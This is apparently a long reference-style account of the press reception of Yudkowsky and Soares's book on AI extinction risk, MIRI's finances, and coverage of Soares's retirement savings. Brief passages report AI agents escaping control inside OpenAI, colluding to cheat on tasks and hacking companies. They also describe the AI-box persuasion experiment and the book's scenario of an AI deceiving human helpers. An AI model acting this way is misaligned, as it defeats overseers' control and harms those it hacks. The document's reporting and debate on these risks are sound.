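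Ball also disliked the parables that open the chapters, which he compared to "a school play about road safety". One is a six-page story about alien birds that keep stones in their nests, meant to show that another intelligence might value something people find pointless. He noticed that in story after story the sceptics scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character and then die horribly. A parable can make an idea easier to grasp, but its ending isn't evidence for the idea, because the author chose it.

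Less than three weeks earlier, The Spectator's World edition had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its feature *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* centered on an interview with Soares, who guessed that someone born today was more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate from high school. The writer also consulted two independent scientists about the argument, whereas Roose had quoted none. The feature ended by calling the book important.

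Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, called the book's scenario "crap". He said that AI cannot think and has no goals of its own, that robots take far longer to deploy than anyone imagines, and that a person chased by a killer robot could shut the door. The last remark doesn't address the book's story, in which an AI called Sable begins by persuading, paying and deceiving human helpers. The claim about goals also looks weaker now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post, describes AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI that summer, cooperated to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. Brooks's better point was that people would have time to stop a malevolent AI. People did regain control in 2026, but the systems involved were far less capable than those the book warns about.

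Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, took the danger seriously but did not accept the call for a halt. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at "2 percent or higher" and supported safety testing and international bodies with the power to pause or shut down AI work. But he thought a halt now was politically impossible, and that the risk had to be weighed against the help AI might give with nuclear war, climate change and disease. A 2 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is in the same range as the hundreds of millions of deaths from illness he hoped AI might help prevent. On Aaronson's figure, the case for a halt is therefore close, and it depends on whether one also counts the generations who would never be born. Soares disagrees with him much more about the probability than about the stakes, and on the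 figure Soares gave Samuel, above 95 percent, the case is overwhelming.

### Religion and worldview

The institute had been compared to a religion since the Summits, and Watkins (2025) made the comparison more personal in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman. Drawing on the critic Frank Kermode, he argued that people invent stories about the end of the world to give history a shape and death a meaning. He wrote that Yudkowsky had always objected to people dying. As a young man, Yudkowsky expected a godlike AI to help put this right, and now he expected one to kill everybody. Watkins quoted Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 at nineteen, and concluded that Yudkowsky had never really been writing about AI, but "about and against death".

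Watkins's interpretation is perceptive about the early essays, in which superintelligence promised more or less everything that religions promise. It explains the book less well, because Yudkowsky had already turned to the danger by about 2003, the year before his brother died. Watkins also admits that he can't say whether AI will kill everyone, which is what a reader of the book most needs to know. Yudkowsky's reply to Horgan about the goblins in the closet applies here too.

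Another rationalist reply appears in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, on LessWrong. Its writer argued that if an intelligence explosion will really happen, the right concepts for describing it will not much resemble the fears and fantasies that people have expressed in religion. This is a sensible principle, but critics can also use it, since the more closely a forecast resembles heaven or hell, the more reason there is to check whether its author took its form from religion.

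Watkins was less reliable on what the book contains. He wrote that Yudkowsky had softened his opinions for the general reader, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". Yudkowsky had proposed conventional strikes in 2023, not nuclear ones. Watkins also implied that the book left the subject out, but ten days earlier Ball had complained that it wanted nuclear powers to attack any country engaged in such research. Soares told The Spectator that countries should bomb data centres as a last resort, even those belonging to a rogue state with nuclear weapons.

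Samuel made the more careful version of the criticism, describing a worldview as a set of basic assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values that all support one another. Together they form a story that can look convincing from outside even if one hidden part is faulty. Samuel found the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", but also found writers who consider AI a normal technology, like electricity, compelling. Samuel compared this to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck but never both at once. Although trained in philosophy, Samuel could not weigh the two sides against each other in the usual way, and took this as a sign that they differed in more than their arguments.

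That diagnosis covers both camps, but the headline accuses only the "doomers" of selling something. Vox's newsletter *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline* did the same, advertising the essay with the line that "AI will kill everyone" is not an argument but a worldview. Samuel's own summary shows that it is an argument. Samuel is really asking whether people who accept the argument would notice if one of its assumptions failed. Soares did not help his case by objecting to the word "risk" on the grounds that nobody in a car careening towards a cliff talks about "gravity risk".

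In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier wrote that the book reaches the same conclusions Yudkowsky had reached when he was imagining a different kind of AI. In 2008 he was imagining systems that programmers wrote by hand, and he expected little from neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He has since admitted that this was a mistake, and the book discusses neural networks at length. Collier thought the shift to neural networks might even have weakened the book's case, since the most capable systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. In the review's harshest sentence, Collier wrote that both authors were "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they failed to revise their beliefs in light of new evidence, as Yudkowsky himself teaches people to do.

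Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was speaking for himself, replied in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He said that what mattered was how powerful a system was and how precisely anyone could set its goals, and that the choice between hand-written programs and neural networks had never been essential. He argued that far more of the possible sufficiently powerful systems would be indifferent to people than would care about them. In his view, neural networks made things worse because people understand a grown system less well than one built from parts. He compared forecasting AI to watching the chess program Stockfish play a person, where everyone knows Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

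Sabien explains well enough why the conclusion could survive a change of technology. But his comparison depends on the AI playing against humanity, which Collier questions in the remark about human writing. Sabien said that MIRI's online supplement had dealt with this point at length before Collier raised it. Samuel's chatbots suggest a possible answer, which is that a model can know what people value and still act otherwise. That makes Collier's hope uncertain but does not prove it wrong.

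Another forum member said that Sabien kept defending milder statements than the one on the cover. The member argued that a superintelligence could be very hard to make safe, and could even "win", without everyone dying, because it might strike a deal with people or act as a tool with no wishes of its own. Sabien denied that he had retreated and warned against trusting scenarios merely because one can imagine them. He also said the review didn't convincingly show that its author had read the book. A forum user called Yarrow thought that MIRI's people habitually met criticism with anger, and that this would hurt them now that their work was persuasion. Still, Yudkowsky had told Horgan which discoveries would make MIRI's work pointless, which suggests that MIRI's worldview isn't closed in the sense that nothing could overturn it.

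In his review of the book for The Atlantic, Adam Becker argued that people who predict destruction by superintelligence help the same companies as those who promise salvation by it, since both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful. Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, calls the review scathing and gives its title as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Religion News Service compared Becker's argument with a harsher claim by the critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who accused some signatories of statements about AI risk of running a con. Their examples included MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon, whom they suspected of wanting money for a research centre.

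The accusation that MIRI was running a con is weak, since MIRI was asking governments to shut the industry down and had lost money on its book. Becker's version doesn't assume bad faith, and it has some historical support, because Altman had credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Even if MIRI's warnings were good advertising for the industry, they could still be true.

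### Torres and the replacement of humanity

Émile Torres made the most serious moral charge, in Truthdig. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone and that governments should stop anyone from building it. But Torres accuses them of objecting to humanity's replacement only if they would consider the replacement worthless, and of hiding this from their readers.

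Torres starts from the title, which most readers will take to mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence. MIRI's 2024 strategy update says in a footnote that never building it would be tragic. Torres reads the book's use of "humanity" as covering both the human species and any technologically altered descendants, so humanity would still exist if people created digital successors and then died out. Torres calls the death of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction", and calls it "final extinction" if the species also leaves no such successors. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction. Superintelligence would then end the human species whether or not it was controlled, either by killing it or by making it obsolete. Torres calls the controlled outcome "digital eugenics".

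Most of the evidence comes from Yudkowsky's interviews. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism but worried that "the organism won't be better". He went further with Daniel Faggella, who favours replacing humanity, saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to bring about superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this was not the choice people face. In a third conversation he wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children once transhuman ones were possible, and compared doing so to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He also mused that one might clear all the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park.

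These quotations show that the charge is partly right. Yudkowsky does not think the survival of *Homo sapiens* outweighs everything else, though the book's readers could easily assume he does. A reviewer for Arc, who found the book worth taking seriously, also thought its authors had played down their transhumanism to build a coalition that could stop frontier AI immediately.

But "hide" is too strong. MIRI had published the footnote itself, and around the time the book came out Yudkowsky told Samuel that superintelligence was the only thing the species could bet on if it was ever to colonise the galaxies. Torres also writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as soon as possible, but the footnote includes the condition that people first know how to build it safely. Torres doesn't quote any remark by Soares alone in support of replacement, so the evidence about him is much weaker.

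The claim that Yudkowsky wants living people eliminated goes beyond what he said. In the passage about children, he accepts that an existing person might choose eternal youth with no upgrades to the brain, which assumes such people are still alive. Clearing humans off the Earth could mean moving them somewhere else. His doubts about having human children are more troubling, because a species can also end when nobody has children. A rule about which children people may ethically have is close to what "eugenics" has traditionally meant. Yudkowsky asked a question and didn't propose such a rule, but his choice of comparison gave Torres good reason to be alarmed.

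The book's argument could be correct whatever its authors hope for in the distant future, and Torres in effect concedes this by supporting a ban. But Torres wants the ban to be permanent, while MIRI wants a temporary one. Torres thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for long and cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent guarantee of safety for a program that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has proved a comparable law about AI. MIRI's mathematicians spent years on the problem Yampolskiy describes, how a system could trust its own rewritten successor, and they neither solved it nor showed that it has no solution.

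Torres also mentioned, as a sign of how seriously MIRI took its own prediction, that the institute did not match its employees' retirement savings.

### The founder in the first paragraph

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI had hoped to rely less on Yudkowsky, and the book helped by separating the argument from him. The Argument's reviewer opened by setting the author aside, and Collier, Aron and Samuel disputed premises that any reader could look up. Soares, whom the Spectator feature described as slight, bearded and softly spoken, gave reporters someone else to interview. NPR's feature, which Michigan Public carried, included his photograph and introduced him as the book's co-author.

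Yudkowsky still drew more of the attention. Ball began with his influence, including the Harry Potter story's links to the cryptocurrency executive Caroline Ellison and the leader of the Zizians. Transformer's *Book Review* opened by comparing him to a figure from Greek tragedy, although it said the book should be a wake-up call and its main complaint was that the book was "such a chore to read". In Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) started with the 2022 "death with dignity" post. Even the admiring Spectator feature started with a 2002 experiment in which someone playing a dangerous AI tried to persuade human gatekeepers to release it, and at least two agreed. It then turned to Yudkowsky's gold top hat and Roko's basilisk.

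Watkins reduced Soares's contribution to curbing his co-author's "logorrhea". That was a joke Soares had more or less made himself, to Roose.

The institute got less attention than Yudkowsky or Soares. Ball never named it, and Samuel identified it as their workplace in Berkeley. Watkins and Torres mentioned Thiel's money, and the Spectator feature said only that Soares had joined Yudkowsky's nonprofit to make "friendly" AI. None of the four full-length pieces by Ball, Watkins, Torres and the Spectator's feature writer mentioned MIRI's mathematics, or that its main research project had largely failed. Both sides could have used the failure, either as evidence that the problem is hard or as a reason to doubt the people describing it.

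### What MIRI thought it had achieved

MIRI said in its year-end appeal that the book had made "a pretty significant splash" and that journalists' reactions were often polarised. The New Yorker, The Guardian and Audible put it on their lists of the year's best books. MIRI said media coverage was not the goal, and that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. The promising signs it reported were mostly impressions: strangers seemed to know more about the issue, conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking.

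On the Effective Altruism Forum, a prospective donor asked which of MIRI's projects had been successes and how anyone could tell. Sabien replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk". He said the same of the agent foundations research, but said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. He didn't give a way to measure success. In 2024, MIRI had set the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and the campaign had not yet achieved it.

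The book helped MIRI reach some members of Congress. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing, and in February he cited it when announcing legislation to keep AI controllable. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. By March MIRI's communications team had grown from five people to thirteen. By June the book was out in seven other languages, including Japanese and Korean, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

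*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, presented Soares as still warning about AI after everyone else had moved on to using it for work, school and children's birthday parties. Only months earlier, MIRI had written that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. Both accounts could be true, since a reporter can mention a danger in passing without readers giving it much thought.

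On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 100 million views within days. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, published on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Duncan (2026) told readers that if they had recently started worrying about the end of the world, a resignation letter was probably the reason. Duncan also wrote at length about Yudkowsky, under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles".

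In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) tried to explain in Fortune why Coxon had succeeded where earlier warnings had not. A similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thought the Overton window was more open than ever to talk of an AI apocalypse. MIRI had set out to achieve this, but he mentioned neither the book nor its authors. He credited public anger about data centres, which most Americans by then opposed, and the way beliefs seem more plausible when widely repeated, whether or not they are true.

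His account may leave out some of MIRI's influence. He cited Sanders, among other politicians, as evidence of the change. Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed him earlier that year.

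## Nate Soares and the retirement account, 2025 to 2026

Profiles of Yudkowsky have repeated the same few personal details since 2001, including his schooling and his hope of saving the world. Coverage of Soares gained a similar detail in August 2025, a month before the book came out, when he told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that he wasn't saving for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Fourteen months later, writers in at least four countries were reporting his lack of retirement savings as news.

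### From one man's savings to an employer's policy

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) also reported a fair amount of Soares's reasoning. Soares thought the industry was moving so fast that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards, and he was now focusing more on "awareness raising" than on research. He compared the companies' safety measures to seat belts in a car heading for a cliff. Wong also quoted Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, who said that the idea of self-improving models becoming conscious was "just not congruent with the reality of how these systems operate". MIRI's argument doesn't require consciousness. Wong concluded that the doomers' concerns had become harder to dismiss, but wanted people to listen mainly because very few people were shaping the technology, with little oversight.

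Futurism's rewrite, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, put the savings in the headline. The plural "experts" had some basis, since Wong had discussed Soares together with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Futurism, a critic of the AI industry, put the label "AI Death Cult" above the headline. Wong had reported a similar insult from an ally of the industry, White House AI czar David Sacks, who used "doomer cult" for people who wanted AI regulation or feared mass unemployment.

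In Truthdig's review of the book, Torres wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were so serious about their prediction that MIRI "doesn't offer 401(k) matching for employees". A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement account that employees pay into from their wages, and many employers add a matching sum. Soares had talked about his own money, but Torres described a policy for all MIRI employees and gave no source.

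The claim may be true, but the public record doesn't settle it. MIRI has a 401(k) plan that had 22 participants in 2024, held $930,109 and took in $144,684 that year, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a summary of the plan's filings. The summary doesn't separate employer contributions from employee contributions. In 2023 contributions averaged $25,803 per participant, more than the $22,500 that most people could legally put in from their own pay, so some of the money probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from MIRI or from savings that new employees transferred from earlier jobs.

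MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher*, an advertisement for a job paying $120,000 to $200,000, lists health insurance and flexible vacation among the benefits but no retirement contribution, though the list may not be complete. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $402,646 spent on employee benefits, about a tenth of what it spent on salaries, but don't break down the total. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertises that it matches retirement contributions in full up to 8 percent of salary.

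Even if MIRI doesn't match employees' retirement contributions, Torres's explanation is a guess, because an employer can decide against matching simply to save money. Having a retirement plan at all fits badly with the idea that MIRI thinks saving for retirement is pointless. Some of its staff were evidently saving through the plan, even though MIRI's leaders doubted they would live to old age.

### "Stopped" or "haven't contributed for a decade"

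In October 2026 Soares mentioned his savings again on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. "I do not save for retirement right now," he told Thompson. He still had a 401(k) from his time at Google but hadn't contributed to it "for a decade". Thompson asked whether he thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and Soares said that was how it looked to him.

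Business Insider wrote up the interview, and its article's web address contains the words "stops saving for retirement". Other headlines used the same verb. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) appeared on 27 October. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) followed the next day and gave the ten years correctly just below the headline. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) ended with "So He's Stopped Saving for Retirement".

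The word "stops" makes an old habit look like a recent decision. Readers could easily believe that Soares had just given up, because they had been reading for weeks about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and OpenAI agents that had hacked another company. Fortune's headline, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), was more accurate, and the article also gave the fullest account of what else Soares told Thompson.

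The missing contributions are weaker evidence of his beliefs than they appear. An employee can pay into a 401(k) only from wages earned at the company that runs it. Soares left Google in 2014, so he could not have kept contributing to that account, whatever he thought about AI. Siviq's filings for MIRI's own plan begin in 2021, when the plan held barely more than it had taken in that year, which suggests it was new. Soares may therefore have had no workplace plan to join in his first years at the institute. He could still have saved in an individual account, and he had told Wong plainly why he didn't. But the estimate he gave Thompson was his opinion in 2026. It can't by itself explain a habit that began around 2016, before MIRI's leaders came to think smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon.

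### "So sure we're all going to die"

Some headlines also understated Soares's estimate, while others overstated it. TechSpot and IBTimes UK wrote that he believed AI "could" wipe out humanity within a decade, which many people with far lower estimates would accept. Wilkins (2026) ended the headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* with "Because He's So Sure We're All Going to Die". Esposito (2026) did much the same in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*, written for the personal-finance site Moneywise, although the summary under the headline gave the figure as over 50 percent. Wilkins's article also gave the correct figure and quoted Soares as saying "I don't think it's inevitable".

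The Ukrainian site InternetUA, which credited Business Insider, began its headline with "Everyone will die" in quotation marks. The phrase matches the second half of the book's title but omits the condition that somebody builds superintelligence first. InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026) gave more context than its headline. It compared Soares's estimate with those of Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had put it above 10 percent. Readers could see from this comparison that Soares was unusually pessimistic even among researchers who took the danger seriously.

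In France, Pujol (2026) accurately translated Soares's statement about his savings in *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite*, but promised to explain why Soares "no longer believes in the future". That description is hard to reconcile with what Soares told Thompson, which was that he was doing everything he could to prevent the catastrophe.

Saving can still make sense with a 50 percent chance of extinction. If $100 in shares grows by 7 percent a year, it becomes about $197 in ten years. If the saver has an even chance of being alive to spend that money, it is worth about $98 on average, so the saver roughly breaks even. Someone who would otherwise be poor in old age would still want to save something. To justify saving nothing, Soares would need a further reason, such as a risk that stays high after the first ten years or a better use for the money now. Describing him as "so sure" gives readers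 a reason for saving nothing that his estimate doesn't provide.

Tech Times UK, InternetUA and Pujol all compared Soares with Elon Musk, who had said in January 2026 that retirement savings might soon be irrelevant. Musk expected AI and robots to make goods and services cheap and provide everyone with a "universal high income". The writers presented the two men as opposites, but both forecasts imply that people have little reason to save for retirement, Soares's because AI would be deadly and Musk's because it would be enormously productive.

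Tiarsmith (2026) addressed that case in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, an article for the finance site 24/7 Wall St. It invited readers to try living on the average retiree's Social Security payment of $2,095 a month and warned that they would lose their employer's match if they stopped saving. Soares had no match to lose if Torres was right about MIRI. The article's picture, judging by its file name, came from the third *Terminator* film.

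### A sign of sincerity or a joke

A personal detail like this can make a warning more believable, because Soares will be poorer in old age if he is wrong. In 2023 Solana doubted that most people who predicted an AI apocalypse really believed in it. Soares's decision not to save for retirement is some evidence that he does, and that MIRI's leaders don't predict extinction only to attract money. Still, readers have only his word that he isn't saving, and he could be wrong even if he is sincere.

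TechSpot treated the detail as both a joke and a serious warning. Under the headline it asked, "Why save when you'll be dead?" and it joked that Soares was looking on the positive side. A few paragraphs later it wrote that apocalyptic warnings were common but "hit a lot harder" when they came from an expert. It also reported part of his argument. Soares said the real question was how an AI would become self-sufficient, not how it would kill people, since for now it needs them to supply electricity and chips. An AI could not survive without people until machines could run power stations and chip factories, so anyone who doubts that machines could do this within ten years has a reason to doubt his estimate.

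Wilkins presented the detail as part of an act, calling Soares a "prolific doom-monger" whose "schtick" was starting to repeat itself, and linked to Tangermann's article from the year before. He was right that the story was old, though Futurism was now running it for the second time. He also objected that attention to future harms makes it easy to overlook present ones, such as scams and suicides linked to chatbots. That is a reason to report on those harms too, but it doesn't show that Soares is mistaken.

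McCullagh used a similar detail in 2001, when he wrote that Yudkowsky skipped school because unfriendly AI might arrive at any moment. In both stories, a man gives up an ordinary plan for the future because he doubts that future will come. Readers can follow such a story without an explanation of AI, which helps explain why personal-finance writers picked it up so easily.

### The former Google engineer

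Reporters have generally portrayed Soares as more conventional than Yudkowsky. Gioino introduced him as one of the best-known names in AI safety, a former Google engineer and the president of MIRI. TechSpot also listed Microsoft as a former employer, mentioned his 12 years of work on alignment and credited him with the book. Its article covered MIRI's ideas without mentioning Yudkowsky, his co-author. MIRI had hoped in 2024 to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. Wilkins, however, called Soares Yudkowsky's "right-hand man" and wrote that their "alarmist tales" had won the pair book deals and access to politicians.

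Reporters could have found eccentric material about Soares too. In June 2015, just after becoming executive director, he invited members of the Effective Altruism Forum to ask him about "mindhacking", a frequent subject of his personal blog. Neither Gioino nor TechSpot mentioned this. They reported where he had worked, while Roose had written about Yudkowsky's hat and erotic fiction.

Soares was an engineer at Google, but the label "former Google engineer" is slightly misleading because it suggests he saw the danger while building AI inside a big company, as Coxon had. He did his AI safety work at MIRI. Wilkins's "machine learning researcher" is also a poor description, since Soares worked mainly on mathematical theory. InternetUA wrote that Soares heads MIRI, but Bourgon is its chief executive. According to MIRI, Soares helps set its vision and strategy.

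Descriptions of the institute were also somewhat out of date. Gioino called it a nonprofit that had "spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as intended", which is true of its past, but in 2025 it spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research. In 2026 MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a channel where its own writers and analysts publish news about AI.

Gioino did report what Soares was campaigning for. Soares said nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a danger as nuclear weapons, and that with unlimited money he would buy the chip supply chain and shut off deliveries. Tech Times UK added that he wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI but allow narrower systems for work such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. This detail makes him sound much less hostile to technology than "doom-monger" does.

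Gioino also reported that Coxon, whose warning was the most widely read of the year, had contacted Soares, MIRI's president, a day or two before resigning. Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said.

Near the end of her article, Gioino quoted Soares on military force. He compared stopping a dangerous AI project to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites, and said he could imagine "being in favor of air strikes on Canadian data centers" if Canada was trying to build superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. Canada has no nuclear weapons, so his example avoids the hardest objection to Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME. But it is a startling thing to say about an American ally. A similar clause in Yudkowsky's essay had produced headlines around the world, whereas Fortune's headline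 was about Soares's 401(k).

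## How the press account of money and standing compares with the record

Reporters interested in Soares's savings could also have looked up MIRI's, because all but the smallest American charities file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives MIRI's income and spending from 2010 to 2024. A LessWrong member who had never donated to the institute went through the earlier returns in *SIAI* (2011), and MIRI publishes audited accounts and a list of donors. When reporters have named a donor, it has usually been Peter Thiel. His gifts mattered a great deal for a few years, but they make up less than 3 percent of what donors have given.

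### A dinner with Thiel

The institute had very little money before Thiel arrived, with about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins may have paid for some of its early work, but no known source gives a figure for their gifts. They do not appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which includes only people who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition.

Emerson told Abate in 2007 that Thiel and Yudkowsky had met through Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, who held regular salons for Silicon Valley thinkers and invited Thiel to dine with Yudkowsky. Abate gives no date, but the dinner must have been before 20 December 2005, when Thiel began matching donations to Yudkowsky's institute up to a total of $100,000, three times what it had owned a year earlier. Thiel joined its board of advisers in February 2006.

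Timelines lists Thiel's support among the achievements of Emerson's leadership, whereas Emerson himself credited Peterson. Both could be right, since keeping a donor for years takes more than one dinner. Emerson is the only source for the dinner, though, and Abate doesn't say whether Emerson was there. Roose and Hagey wrote in 2025 about a different meeting, at which Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

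### Who paid, and what reporters wrote

Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, became a major donor at the end of 2010. He and Edwin Evans, who now sits on MIRI's board, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. Tallinn has given $1,631,447 in total, about $4,000 more than the Thiel Foundation.

MIRI later received much larger sums from Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million in October 2017, according to the funder's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, and added $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy 2019). By July 2022 its grants totaled more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum.

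People who had grown rich on Ethereum, the system Frank admired in Harper's, probably gave even more. Ethereum's inventor, Buterin, has given $5,411,216. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the largest donors, apparently in order of size, and the first is an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. Open Philanthropy is second, with $15.9 million, so the anonymous investor probably gave more than that.

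In the table, income means total revenue, and a dash means no figure is available. The 2009 figure comes from interview notes by GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky (2011). The 2025 figure comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, which also counts paper gains on investments.

| Year | Income | Large gifts | What reporters wrote about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | Thiel: $100,000 in matching money | |
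| 2007 | – | Thiel: $125,000; Robert Zahra: $123,000; Brian Cartmell: $75,000 | Abate: Thiel would not say how much he had given |
| 2009 | $0.63 million | – | Myers: Thiel had given "more than $100,000" |
| 2010 | $0.91 million | Thiel: about $250,000; Tallinn and Evans: up to $125,000 in matching money | |
| 2012 | $1.63 million | – | |
| 2015 | $1.66 million | 263 donors in the summer: $631,957 | Harper's: support owed as much to Yudkowsky's rhetoric as to technical skill |
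| 2017 | $5.94 million | Open Philanthropy: $3.75 million; an Ethereum investor: amount unpublished | |
| 2019 | $4.76 million | Open Philanthropy: $2.65 million over two years | |
| 2021 | $25.56 million | The Ethereum investor who also gave in 2018: amount unpublished | |
| 2023 | $1.86 million | – | Asher: Thiel and Buterin were past donors |
| 2024 | $1.53 million | – | |
| 2025 | $4.58 million | About 350 donors: $1.8 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund: $1.6 million in matching money | Watkins and Torres: mentioned Thiel's money |
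| 2026 | – | Dustin Moskovitz: $10 million; an anonymous donor: $2.9 million | |

### Was it "Thiel-funded"?

The tax returns show that Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, which was 39 percent of the $323,000 total of that year's three large gifts. His share of all donations that year must have been lower, since other people gave too. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* gives a higher figure, crediting him with half of a $400,000 matching fund that May, or $200,000.

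In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky they roughly estimated that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share between 36 and 50 percent. The return for 2010 lists more income, with $756,002 in donations and $158,891 from programmes such as the Summit. On those figures Thiel gave 33 percent of donations and 27 percent of total income. A LessWrong commenter's guess that he gave more than everybody else combined was therefore wrong for that year.

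The Thiel Foundation has given MIRI a total of $1,627,000. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed it as a past donor that had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. If the total includes the gifts already mentioned, the foundation gave about $1.15 million in all other years combined. Even if all of that arrived between 2011 and 2014, it would have been 27 percent of the donations in those four years.

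It was therefore fair to call the Singularity Institute "Thiel-funded" in the sense that Thiel was one of its largest donors, but he did not pay for most of it. His money may have mattered more than its share suggests, because it came when the institute had so little. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of the LessWrong member's study, called the institute "heavily dependent" on him and judged that it could not have offered its services without his initial support. But he had apparently stopped giving before Harper's published Frank's report in January 2015, so his last large gift was at least ten years old when Watkins and Torres brought him up in 2025.

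Two reporters tried to say how much Thiel had given. When Thiel refused to give Abate a figure, Abate reported the refusal, so readers at least knew that the amount was undisclosed. He could have added the $100,000 from the matching drive, which had been a public appeal. Myers's figure in Forbes was true but low, because Thiel's gifts in 2006 and 2007 alone came to about $225,000.

Thiel is a useful name for a journalist because readers know his politics. Far fewer readers have heard of Open Philanthropy, which has given MIRI nearly ten times as much as Thiel has, or of Buterin, who has given more than three times as much. Ball connected Caroline Ellison with Yudkowsky through the Harry Potter story, but the donor list shows a more direct connection, because it records $132,226 from Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm she ran.

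### Whether the warnings brought in money

Critics have sometimes suspected MIRI of predicting extinction because the prediction brings in money. Until 2026, its accounts offered little support for that suspicion. Donors gave $25.8 million in 2021, and MIRI lived on that money for much of the next four years. In 2024, when it began campaigning for a halt to AI development, donations fell to $595,907, the lowest of the fifteen years that ProPublica covers, while spending reached $6.5 million. Donations were low partly because MIRI had run no fundraiser since 2019. It dropped one planned for 2024 when it found that it had just over two years of reserves.

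*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provided only a small share of MIRI's income. Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593 in 2025, about 8 percent of the total. MIRI spent almost as much, $350,309, on advertising that year, up from $250 in 2024.

The money came afterwards, starting with a December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, which had a goal of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million, including $582,427 on the last day. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to close the gap. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. A critic can now say that the campaign attracted money, though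 only after MIRI had spent years running down its savings.

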